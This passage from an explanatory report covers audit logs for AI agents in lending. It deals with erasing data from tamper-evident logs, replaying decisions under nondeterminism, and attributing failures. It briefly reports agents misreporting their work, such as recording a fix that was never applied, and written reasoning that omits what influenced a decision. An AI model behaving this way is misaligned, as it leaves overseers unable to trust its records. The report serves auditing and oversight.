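An application's trace holds the applicant's income and debts, and may also include information about other people, such as the co-borrower on a joint loan or relatives named in a bank statement. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of a run, so it is not enough to check only the letters the firm sends.

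Traces also collect passwords and access keys. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's work with coding agents and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records across 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts written by a person. The other 1,282 were the agents' messages and tool-call arguments, because agents repeat secrets and pass them into commands. A filter that ran before storage left no matches in the final log, though both the filter and the count could miss a secret that doesn't resemble a known pattern.

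The lender should always remove passwords and keys, which almost never explain a refusal. Identifying details are harder to handle. *SlotGuard* (2026) gives the example of a file path containing "legal" and "layoff_bob", which reveals something about Bob even if nobody opens the file. The paper's method replaces such details with labelled placeholders before a transcript reaches the model's supplier.

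In the loan case, if the lender's filter replaced every account number with "[removed]", the log would show two car loans of 240, and a reader couldn't tell whether they were the same loan. Giving each account its own code would keep the duplicate visible, because "account A" would appear twice.

### Erasing data from a log that must not change

Under the GDPR, a firm may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation). People can ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse while the law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim. An applicant therefore usually can't make a lender delete the record of a loan it refused last month. Once those reasons end, the lender must remove the data, but an auditor who finds a gap in the chain of records can't tell whether the lender deleted a record lawfully or to hide awkward evidence.

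The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, where the conflict is sharpest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, states in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The guidelines only partly cover chains that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that its safeguards could be useful there too.

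#### Keeping the content apart from the hashes

The lender can store the content of each record in an ordinary database and put only a hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the content without breaking the chain. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft protocol for people and agents working together, recommends something similar but notes that the protocol hasn't fully solved confidentiality.

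Somebody could work out a short value, such as an income, by testing guesses against the remaining hash. To prevent this, the lender hashes the content together with a salt, a long random number that it stores beside the content and deletes with it. Without the salt, nobody can test a guess. The EDPB accepts this method in principle, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. It considers plain hashes generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain. Sharif's draft nevertheless uses plain hashes and recommends keeping the hash even after the firm erases the content.

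Sharif's method of deletion has a second weakness. The lender replaces the erased record with a "tombstone" that gives the date and reason for the deletion. The next record contains a hash of the original, so the replacement breaks the chain. The tombstone therefore includes the original hash, and checking software accepts the break. But no later hash covers the date and reason, so an employee could delete awkward evidence, cite the GDPR as the reason and change the date afterwards.

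*aiAuthZ* (2026) handles erasure better. Its chain covers hashes of the stored content rather than the content itself, so erasing the content doesn't break the chain. The system also adds each erasure to the chain as a new entry, which protects the record of the deletion.

#### Destroying the key

The lender can also encrypt the content and later destroy the key. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including backups that would be slow to find and edit. This method fails if somebody has already copied the key or later breaks the encryption, and the EDPB still counts encrypted personal data as personal data.

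The lender also has to destroy the right key. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each event's key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting only the event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. Destroying the batch key would erase other applicants' records too, unless the lender first re-encrypted them under a new key. Giving each application its own random key is simpler. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the country, the remaining metadata and the firm's retention policy.

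Whichever method the lender chooses, erasure removes some evidence. The log can still show that an agent refused application 20417 on 14 January, but no longer that the credit file counted a loan twice.

#### Correcting a mistake without hiding it

The applicant can also ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, including the total of 1,440. Overwriting that total in the log would destroy the proof that the lender used a wrong figure. The lender should instead correct its live database and record the January error in a new log entry. The EDPB accepts in some cases that a later entry can cancel an earlier one that remains visible, which here also helps the applicant by preserving the proof.

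### Who may read the log

The people who run the agent should not administer its log, and neither they nor the log's administrators should hold the signing key. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two supporting entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls, one on dividing duties between people and one on protecting audit information from unauthorised change and deletion.

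People should also have access only to the parts of the record they need. A developer fixing a slow tool needs times and error codes, not bank statements. With Bindschaedler and colleagues' separate keys, a firm can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works only while the firm controls the keys, because a court order to hand over a batch key would expose the entire batch.

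Each time somebody opens a trace, the lender should record who opened it, when and for which case. The EDPB gives access records as an example of the controls a firm should assess. These records reveal misuse only after it happens, and only if somebody reads them. An administrator who copies the files straight from the disk may leave no record. Encrypting the content and keeping the keys in a separate system helps, because anyone who wants to read the files must then request a key.

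### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that might matter to a lawsuit or investigation. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge act against a party that should have preserved electronic evidence but lost it because it failed to take reasonable care. The most severe penalties apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

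Automatic deletion makes it easy to break a legal hold by accident. When the applicant threatens to sue, the lender must stop anything under case number 20417 from being deleted, including the vendor's copies. It must also preserve the encryption keys and salts, since destroying a key has the same effect as deleting the file. The refusal may also depend on records without a case number, such as the prompt template and the 43% policy in force that day.

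A legal hold should cover only relevant records and end with the dispute. Otherwise a lender could use one lawsuit to justify keeping every applicant's data forever. The GDPR also gives applicants the right to ask the lender to keep data they need for a legal claim, even when the lender no longer needs it.

### Surveillance and liability

A log detailed enough to expose a careless approval also shows how fast each employee works, which cases they linger over and when they take breaks. A manager could use approval times to set quotas, which would encourage the hurried approvals the log was meant to reveal. Staff who expect this have a reason to game the record, as some of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described. The lender can reduce the risk by stating in advance what it will use approval times for and keeping them out of routine performance reviews. The lender's record of who opened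 the log would show whether managers kept to this.

Firms worry, with good reason, that a detailed log gives their opponents evidence. If a lender's agent wrote "car loan may be a duplicate" and nobody acted on it, the applicant's lawyer would quote that line in court. A lender that had recorded only the word "declined" could at least say it didn't know about the possible duplicate. Complete logs of 2,000 applications a day would also help a claimant show that the same error affected many people.

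This gives the lender a reason to want a less detailed log, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to accept one. The log did not cause the wrong refusal in the loan case, and a full log can also protect the lender. Most complaints about refusals don't involve a duplicated loan, and in those cases a full record lets the lender show that it used the right figures.

The lender's incentive to record little depends on who bears the uncertainty when the log lacks the relevant evidence, a question Zhao raises. If the applicant always bears it, the lender gains by recording little. Treating every gap as proof of wrongdoing would also be unfair, because logs can be lost by accident, as in Zhao's example of a failed storage migration. Zhao proposes that auditors report a lost log as a failure in itself, separate from whether the firm broke the rule. A supervisor that penalised that failure would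 give lenders less reason to keep thin logs, without assuming that the applicant had been treated wrongly.

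## Replaying a past decision

A lender with a protected record can revisit a decision in three ways. It can read the stored trace, rerun the agent with the original tool responses, or rerun it with live tools. Only the two reruns count as replay, which *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) defines as a repeated run under a stated configuration, followed by a comparison with the retained records.

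### Three ways to revisit the refusal

Suppose the lender revisits application 20417 in March, after the credit bureau has removed the duplicated car loan payment:

| Operation | Monthly debts | Likely result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stored trace | 1,440 | Refusal, as recorded | What happened in January? |
| Rerun with stored tool responses | 1,440 | Refusal | What does the agent do with January's data? |
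| Rerun with live tools | 1,200 | Approval | What would the agent decide today? |

The live rerun produces the right decision for the applicant, but it doesn't explain the January refusal. The agent applied the same rule to different data in March, but someone who saw only the refusal and the later approval might conclude that it decides at random. A live rerun can also have real effects, such as a second letter to the applicant, so the lender should first disconnect any tool that acts on the outside world.

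Reading the trace is the best way to explain the loan refusal, because it involves no new output from the model. The stored credit file, for example, lists account 4471 twice. A rerun with stored responses helps with other questions, such as whether the agent would usually refuse an applicant with these figures.

That second kind of rerun is hard because the agent may not repeat its earlier requests. In March it might ask for the applicant's bank statements, which it never requested in January, so the lender has no stored response to give it. Khatchadourian therefore wants an explicit rule for requests that have no stored response. The safest rule is to stop the rerun and report where it departed from the original. If the harness returned the next stored response instead, the agent would get a credit file when it had asked for bank statements. If the agent's tools can change data, the lender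 also has to reset the simulated data before each rerun.

The lender has to hold more than the tool responses fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, adds the assembled prompt, the agent's memory, the list of available tools and the policies in force. The lender also has to hold the clock fixed. If the harness puts today's date in the prompt, the agent may decide that a credit file from January is out of date and request a new one.

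### Sampling and seeds

Even with all of this fixed, the model may return a different completion. A model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every candidate a score. The software converts the scores z into probabilities with

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, and then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example in which a customer service agent chooses between four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of looking up the order rises to 87%.

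A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which tool the harness runs, and that tool's result then changes every later prompt.

A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers by a set procedure, so it fixes those numbers but not the probabilities of the agent's actions. Suppose the random number is 0.6365 and the agent looks up the order whenever that number is below the probability of the lookup. With the same seed, the agent looks up the order if the probability is 0.637 but escalates the case if it is 0.636.

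### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so chance should play no part. But the scores can vary slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them, which can make the total depend on the order of addition. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

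A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the other customers' requests affect only how the server groups the additions. Their data doesn't enter the answer. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a different grouping can change which one ranks first.

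Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated the effect in September 2025. The company gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

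The replacement was slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. Later designs limit the slowdown by making output repeatable only for the requests that need it. *LLM-42* does this by checking the output and redoing it where necessary, while *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and shape of the batch. A lender that runs its own model can use these methods, but one that rents a model over the internet can use them only if the supplier offers them.

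### What suppliers promise

Model suppliers acknowledge that fixing the seed may not reproduce an output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when it alters the configuration behind the model. It says this may happen a few times a year. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Cohere says that updates to a model may invalidate a seed.

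Some newer models don't offer these controls. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature the customer sets. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and lets it call tools only through the newer Responses API. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports finding no seed setting in that API. If that is still true, a lender cannot fix the seed for an agent built on GPT-6.2.

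The model may also be unavailable by the time someone wants to replay a decision. Anthropic's *Migration guides* already cover Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor to a model that Khatchadourian tested in July. American lenders keep application records for 25 months, and a supplier could replace its model several times in that period. A lender that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy, but to replay a decision it would also need the same software and hardware, since a different graphics chip can round numbers differently.

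A rerun that starts partway through a run also needs the model's earlier reasoning blocks, which are easy to lose. By default, Claude Opus 5 returns these blocks with a signature but no readable text, and Anthropic tells developers to pass them back to the model when it uses tools. If an engineer discarded the blocks to save space because they looked empty, the lender could not rebuild the next request exactly.

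### The 2025 output-drift study

Finance researchers first tested whether a model produces the same text when given the same input again. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) had five models answer questions about company filings, write client summaries and write database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched.

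At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave the same output on every run of all three tasks. A model with 70 billion parameters was 75% consistent on the company filings, and GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent on each task. Raising the temperature to 0.2 cut one small model's consistency on the filings to 56%, although each small model still produced the same database queries on every run.

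Sixteen runs can't establish perfect repeatability, because Khatchadourian and Franco's 95% confidence interval for a perfect score runs from 80.6% to 100%. Their measure is also strict, since two refusals with the same reasons would count as different if one said "monthly" and the other "per month".

They conclude that larger models are unsuitable for regulated work, because variation at that scale comes from the model's design. That is hard to reconcile with the Feynman test, where a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B repeated its outputs exactly once the serving software was changed. That software is a more likely cause of the variation than the number of parameters.

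### Same decision, different steps

Khatchadourian then turned to agents, where the steps can vary as well as the text. *Replayable Financial Agents* covers 2,957 runs of two invented tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent reviewed a suspicious transaction and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the other, it fixed, escalated or quarantined an error in financial data. Each of the twelve configurations paired a model with a task. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and models rented from suppliers ran each three times.

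With Claude Sonnet 4 on the data errors, the agent made the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order every time in only 26%. Some of the variation in tool calls may be harmless, such as two independent lookups in reverse order. But in 44% of cases, at least one run used a tool that another run did not.

In one case, the data contained a negative trade price. The recorded decision was quarantine in all three runs, but the agent called the tool for alerting a person in only one. A firm that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

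A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, did the opposite in three suspicious-transaction cases, calling the same tools in the same order each time but reaching different decisions. Comparing only the steps would therefore also miss some changes.

Khatchadourian describes serious gaps in the records behind these figures. If the software could not find a decision in the agent's answer, it filled in a default without marking it as a default. For data errors the default was quarantine, so even the agreement on the negative price may be partly an artefact of that default. The logs also listed Claude's temperature as zero, although the software never sent a temperature to the supplier. A lender should record the request it actually sends, because the settings file may not match it.

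### The July 2026 runs

A later study, DFAH-Bench, recorded the arguments and results of each tool call as well as the tool's name. On July 23, 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same kind of cases, 50 suspicious transactions and 50 data errors:

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
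| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These percentages measure something different from the 84% and 26% above. Here, a case's score is the share of its runs that gave the most common result. If two runs escalate and one quarantines, the case scores 67%, whereas the earlier study would have counted it as a failure. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared, and the table doesn't show that newer models are more consistent. Even when all three runs reached the same decision, their full steps differed in about two-thirds of cases for both models.

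Case DQ-003 shows why logging only tool names is not enough. Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the case each time. One of those tools searched for earlier fixes. In the first run, the agent searched for "missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two, it searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation, so it had a precedent only in those two runs.

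In the same case, the agent also worded its reason for escalating differently each time. The study counts each wording as a different set of steps, so some of the variation in the table is only in wording. Agreement on the results the tools returned was still only 54% for Terra and 57% for Sonnet 5, although a tool that repeats the agent's wording in its reply would lower those figures too.

An older set of runs in DFAH-Bench, some of which also appear in *Replayable Financial Agents*, shows more clearly what changes. In 627 cases every run reached the same decision, but in 122 of these the list of tools varied. In 17 of the 122, only the order of the tools changed, and in 58 the agent only repeated a tool more or fewer times. In the remaining 47, it used different tools. In one case a small model recorded the decision "auto_fix" in all eight runs, but in one of them it checked the fix and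 never called the tool to apply it. A lender's agent could likewise record a refusal and fail to send the letter.

The July figures leave out 30 of the 600 runs because ten runs had an invalid record and Khatchadourian excluded all three runs of each affected case. That left Sonnet 5 with 44 data-error cases, one short of the planned minimum. In the earlier study, Claude Opus 4 covered only 25 of the 50 data errors. All the cases are synthetic, and no independent expert judged whether a change in the steps mattered financially. The percentages show that agents can take quite different steps and still reach the same decision, but they are poor estimates of how often a bank's agent would do so.

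### How many reruns are enough

The number of repeats has a large effect on how stable an agent appears. Suppose an agent refuses a certain application 90% of the time and approves it 10% of the time, with each run independent of the others. The probability that k runs all agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

The chance that all runs agree is 0.729 + 0.001, or 73%, for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is the same, but eight runs give it more chances to differ. This complicates comparisons within *Replayable Financial Agents*, which ran local models eight times per case and rented ones three times. The small model Qwen 2.5 made the same decision in all eight runs on 94% of the data errors. That is more impressive than it looks next to Sonnet 4's 84%, because Sonnet 4 had only three runs.

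A single rerun establishes little, because by the same formula this agent's original decision and one rerun would agree 82% of the time. The lender would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. That many reruns is practical for one disputed application, but not for every application.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

If a rerun with January's stored responses also ends in refusal, the lender has shown that its agent can reach the recorded decision from the recorded data, but not that the agent took the same steps in January. Agreement also does not prove that the log is complete, since agreement scores stayed perfect when Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record.

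A match doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the log either. If an employee had altered an account number to disguise the duplicate, the debts would still add up to 1,440 and the rerun would still produce a refusal.

A match is even weaker evidence that the decision was right. In the runs Khatchadourian used for the deletion test, one small model was required to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more, but it chose to investigate a difference of 2,000 cents instead all three times.

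A mismatch is harder to interpret because it has more possible causes. If the rerun approved the loan on the January figures, the reason could be chance, a busy server, a new version of the model, a setting that the lender failed to record or a false entry in the log. Further reruns narrow down the cause. If 29 out of 30 refuse, the approval was probably a rare variation. If all 30 approve, something has changed since January or the record is missing something that mattered. Replay is one of several tools for finding out which.

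A mismatch is much more informative if the lender can reproduce outputs exactly. With the same model, software, hardware and settings, and with calculations that don't depend on batch size, the stored prompt should produce the stored completion word for word. Any difference would then mean that the log records the prompt, the completion or the set-up incorrectly. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such controlled runs for testing and for investigating incidents, but don't suggest that every agent should work this way in normal use.

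### Should regulated firms require identical outputs?

Khatchadourian and Franco call reproducibility "non-negotiable" for credit assessments and argue that a bank must be able to show regulators that identical customers get identical decisions. They recommend small models at temperature zero for credit and regulatory reporting, and larger models only for less critical work.

There is a good case for making decisions exactly repeatable. A lender would struggle to defend a refusal that depended on how busy a server was, and the applicant gains nothing from it. Exact repetition would also make replay a real check on the log. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", and the Feynman test supports this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) instead presents variability as essential to AI systems, but its argument is stronger for uses such as brainstorming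 than for lending.

The legal argument for identical outputs is weaker. Khatchadourian and Franco cite guidance that decisions should be consistent and traceable, but two letters can give the same decision and reasons in different words. Neither Article 12 of the AI Act nor Regulation B requires identical outputs.

A system can also repeat a decision that is wrong, and Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured only repeatability. In DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian tested two automatic checks that decided whether a banking agent's proposed action could go ahead, asking each about 108 invented situations three times. The more consistent check had agreement of 98.7%, against 93.1% for the other, but it followed the written rules only 54.5% of the time, against 82.6%. A bank that chose between them on consistency would have picked the check that followed the rules less often. That check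 gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations.

In the loan case, a repeatable agent would have refused application 20417 every time, because the fault was in the credit file. A rule that pushed lenders towards small models could make such mistakes more common, if a more capable model would have noticed the repeated account number.

Making the output repeatable can also hide a close call. If the agent is almost evenly split between approval and refusal, a repeatable set-up will return the same answer each time, but a trivial change in how the applicant describes their job might reverse it. Running the case several times with ordinary sampling would give the lender a better chance of spotting the problem.

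Requiring stable decisions and reasons would make more sense than requiring identical text. The lender can leave the division and the comparison with the 43% limit to ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. It can also rerun a sample of past applications with stored responses and send any that produce mixed decisions to a person. Exact repetition is worthwhile where the lender runs its own model and can limit the slower mode to credit decisions, but storing the credit file should take priority.

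## Finding the step and the party responsible

When a run ends badly, somebody has to identify the step that went wrong and the component that took it, which researchers call failure attribution. In the loan case, the duplicated payment arrived in step 2, when the agent requested the right file but received a faulty one. The agent's own mistake, if it made one, was to use the total in step 3 without noticing that account 4471 appeared twice. The member of staff in step 6 could still have stopped the refusal.

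### The decisive step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. A run can contain several, so the definition picks the earliest:

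t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t turns failure into success }

Correcting step 3 in the loan case brings the ratio under the limit, and the lender approves the loan. Correcting step 6 could also lead to approval, but step 3 comes first, so the agent is responsible under this rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. They count a mistake as recoverable while a later component still has the job of catching it, so if one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, they blame the verifier. Applying this rule to the same record in the loan case puts the blame on the approver.

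Both answers are useful to an engineer, because step 3 is where the lender could add a check for duplicates and step 6 is where an existing safeguard failed. But Chen and colleagues move the blame only to a component that is explicitly responsible for checking. If the approval screen showed just the ratio and the limit, the approver could not check the credit file, and the blame should go back to step 3. Without this condition, a firm could clear its agent of almost any error by adding a human approver after it.

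Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed failed runs whose success depended on the final state of a database, and reports that most of the failures had no decisive action under its rule. Some were omissions, where the agent never made a change it should have made. The loan case is also partly an omission, because nobody looked for duplicates. The agent could have done so at step 3, 4 or 5.

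### Who&When and TraceElephant

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together on research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models did much worse. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

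The models had a handicap, since the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases a developer couldn't reliably find the failure from such a log. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full prompts, tool logs and configurations. They then gave an investigating model more or less of this material:

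| What the investigating model had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and the chance to rerun parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without metadata (configuration and system design) | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs and metadata cuts step accuracy by nearly half but reduces component accuracy much less. An investigator can often guess that the web-browsing agent was at fault without knowing what it read, but needs its inputs to find the exact step. This is good experimental support for storing whole prompts. The investigating model also had the correct answer to each task, and without it the full-trace scores fall to 59.1% and 26.1%.

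Early mistakes are particularly hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. The duplicated payment enters the loan run early, and every later step looks reasonable.

Even with all the information available, the model picked the wrong step about two-thirds of the time. The runs were longer than the one in the loan case, averaging 20 to 30 model calls in two of the systems. A lender might get better results on short assessments, but it still shouldn't let such a tool decide who is to blame.

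### Later methods in 2026

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to compare the wording of the records within a run and pick the one most likely to contain the decisive error. The program finds the exact step in 90.86% of cases on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of 6,257 failures that researchers made by inserting errors into runs. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, it finds the exact step in 27.06% of cases.

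That is not directly comparable with the 30.3% above, because RecordRoute used only outputs and tool results, with each record cut to 800 characters. The 17% in the bottom row is a fairer comparison, although RecordRoute, unlike the investigating model, had trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same split in *ReCast*. Their method, which trains on a language model's internal activations as the model processes a run, reaches 91.42% on the inserted errors. On two of TraceElephant's three systems it reaches 35.69% and 27.04%, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for Chen and colleagues, so the average is roughly unchanged.

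The inserted errors are probably easy to find because they leave recognizable traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help a predictor find the faulty step without checking the work. In one of their own tests, Duan and colleagues masked the content words in every record, and RecordRoute still found the faulty step 86.75% of the time. A method that can find errors without reading the content is unlikely to help with a credit file that is wrong in substance but normal in form. Buyers should ask a supplier who advertises 90% accuracy where the errors in its tests came from.

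General-purpose models have improved more convincingly. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the faulty step in Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.38% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.29% of the long ones. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested had scored 8.77% on the long runs. The long-run scores in the newer study are all multiples of 1/28, so it apparently used only 28 long runs. One more correct answer would therefore add almost four points.

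Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements about which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agent to start by searching the web and the other was happy for it to start by writing code. A benchmark with one correct answer per run would mark at least one of them wrong. The paper instead keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them.

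A lender could do the same with two or three reviewers. If one blames step 3 and another blames step 6, they may agree on all the facts but disagree about whose job it was to catch the duplicate. The lender can resolve that disagreement in its procedures, but not by using a better model.

For now these tools are most useful for shortlisting the steps where a failure may have originated. On 126 natural failures from another benchmark, RecordRoute's top three candidates included the right step 77.78% of the time, compared with 34.60% for three random picks. The runs averaged about nine steps. A shortlist would save a reviewer some reading, though less in a seven-step loan assessment than in a long investigation.

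### Testing a suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a trace, even carefully and with better models, can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the run to the point before the suspected cause, change only that cause, let the agent continue, and compare the result with a restored run left unchanged.

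In the loan case, the lender would restart the agent at step 3 perhaps 30 times with one of the two car loan entries removed and the total corrected, then another 30 times with the original file. If all the edited runs end in approval and all the unedited ones end in refusal, the duplicate caused the agent's refusal.

The unedited runs are worth paying for because they show whether the restoration worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so a lender that compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed the differences.

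This experiment works on software. Nobody can restore the approver to the morning of 14 January and show them a different screen.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

An investigator usually starts with a claim in the decision, such as "your debts are too high for your income" in a refusal letter, and works backwards through the trace. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for this. The tool runs alongside an agent, copies its session records, and arranges them into a graph of claims, actions, files and checks, joined by labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "supports" and "checked by".

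Applied to the loan case, the path back from the letter might look like this:

| Item | Link to the item before it | What the reviewer can open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: debts too high | | The refusal letter |
| Ratio of 45%, limit of 43% | Supports the claim | The completion with the calculation |
| Total of 1,440 | The calculation uses it | The prompt that contained the total |
| Credit file | Contains the total | The stored file, with account 4471 twice |
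| No item | Nothing checked the file | |

The last row is the most valuable. A chronological log contains no entry for a check that nobody made, so a reader has to notice that the check is missing. In a graph, the credit file has no "checked by" link, and a reviewer can search for every important input that lacks one.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two coding agents' sessions. In one, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests had passed. The graph showed two test runs separately, one covering the main behaviour and one covering an error case that the agent had thought of afterwards, so a reviewer could see how much each pass covered. These were demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph helped reviewers find more mistakes or find them faster.

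The graph can also be wrong. Ordinary code copies the underlying records, but a language model decides which records belong together and how they are linked. The model could draw a "checked by" link from the credit file to step 4, even though the agent only looked up the policy limit in that step. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid and keep the original records one click away. An auditor should cite those records rather than the graph.

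Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, go further and have a model assign blame from a similar graph. Some of their rules are sensible for human reviewers too. An error that a later step corrects gets no blame. The planning agent is responsible if it keeps giving the same instruction despite error messages, but if it changes the plan sensibly and the agent doing the work keeps failing, the working agent is responsible. For bad data, the reviewer traces the value back to the first step that turned good input into a bad result. In the loan case, that search leads outside the run because the value was already wrong when it arrived.

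Their system reached 29.31% step accuracy on the long Who&When runs and 52.00% on the short ones. Jin and colleagues reran it with another model and got 24.14% and 39.78%, which is a reason to test such a tool with the model one intends to use.

### What the written reasoning is worth

A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its decision. In the loan case, the reasoning could describe the arithmetic accurately and still leave out something that influenced the model.

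To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Kim and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 which found that models do not always disclose such influences. Those models are now old, and a rate measured on exam questions would not tell a lender much about its own agent. The lender could run the same test itself by changing the applicant's postcode in a few hundred stored cases, rerunning them, and counting how often the decision changes and how often the reasoning mentions the postcode.

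In a more recent study, Zheng and colleagues compared what a model writes with the information it contains. When asked to find the faulty step in short runs, the small model Qwen 7B was right at most 14.29% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations was right 47.62% of the time. The classifier had labelled examples to learn from and the model did not, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the model contained relevant information that didn't appear in its answers.

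A lack of doubt in the reasoning is also weak evidence that the agent checked anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on maths and logic problems in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Models seem less likely to correct a mistake in their own reasoning than the same mistake attributed to another source, so a lender that wants the figures checked again should use a separate agent or program.

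The statements in a reasoning text can be very useful. If the agent noted a possible duplicate and refused anyway, the lender has to explain why the note led to no action. If the reasoning uses 1,440, the reviewer can look for that number in the credit file. Omissions are much harder to use, because the postcode may have affected the decision even if the reasoning never mentions it. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the most important part of a trace is the context each model call received, rather than the reasoning.

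### When the log is missing

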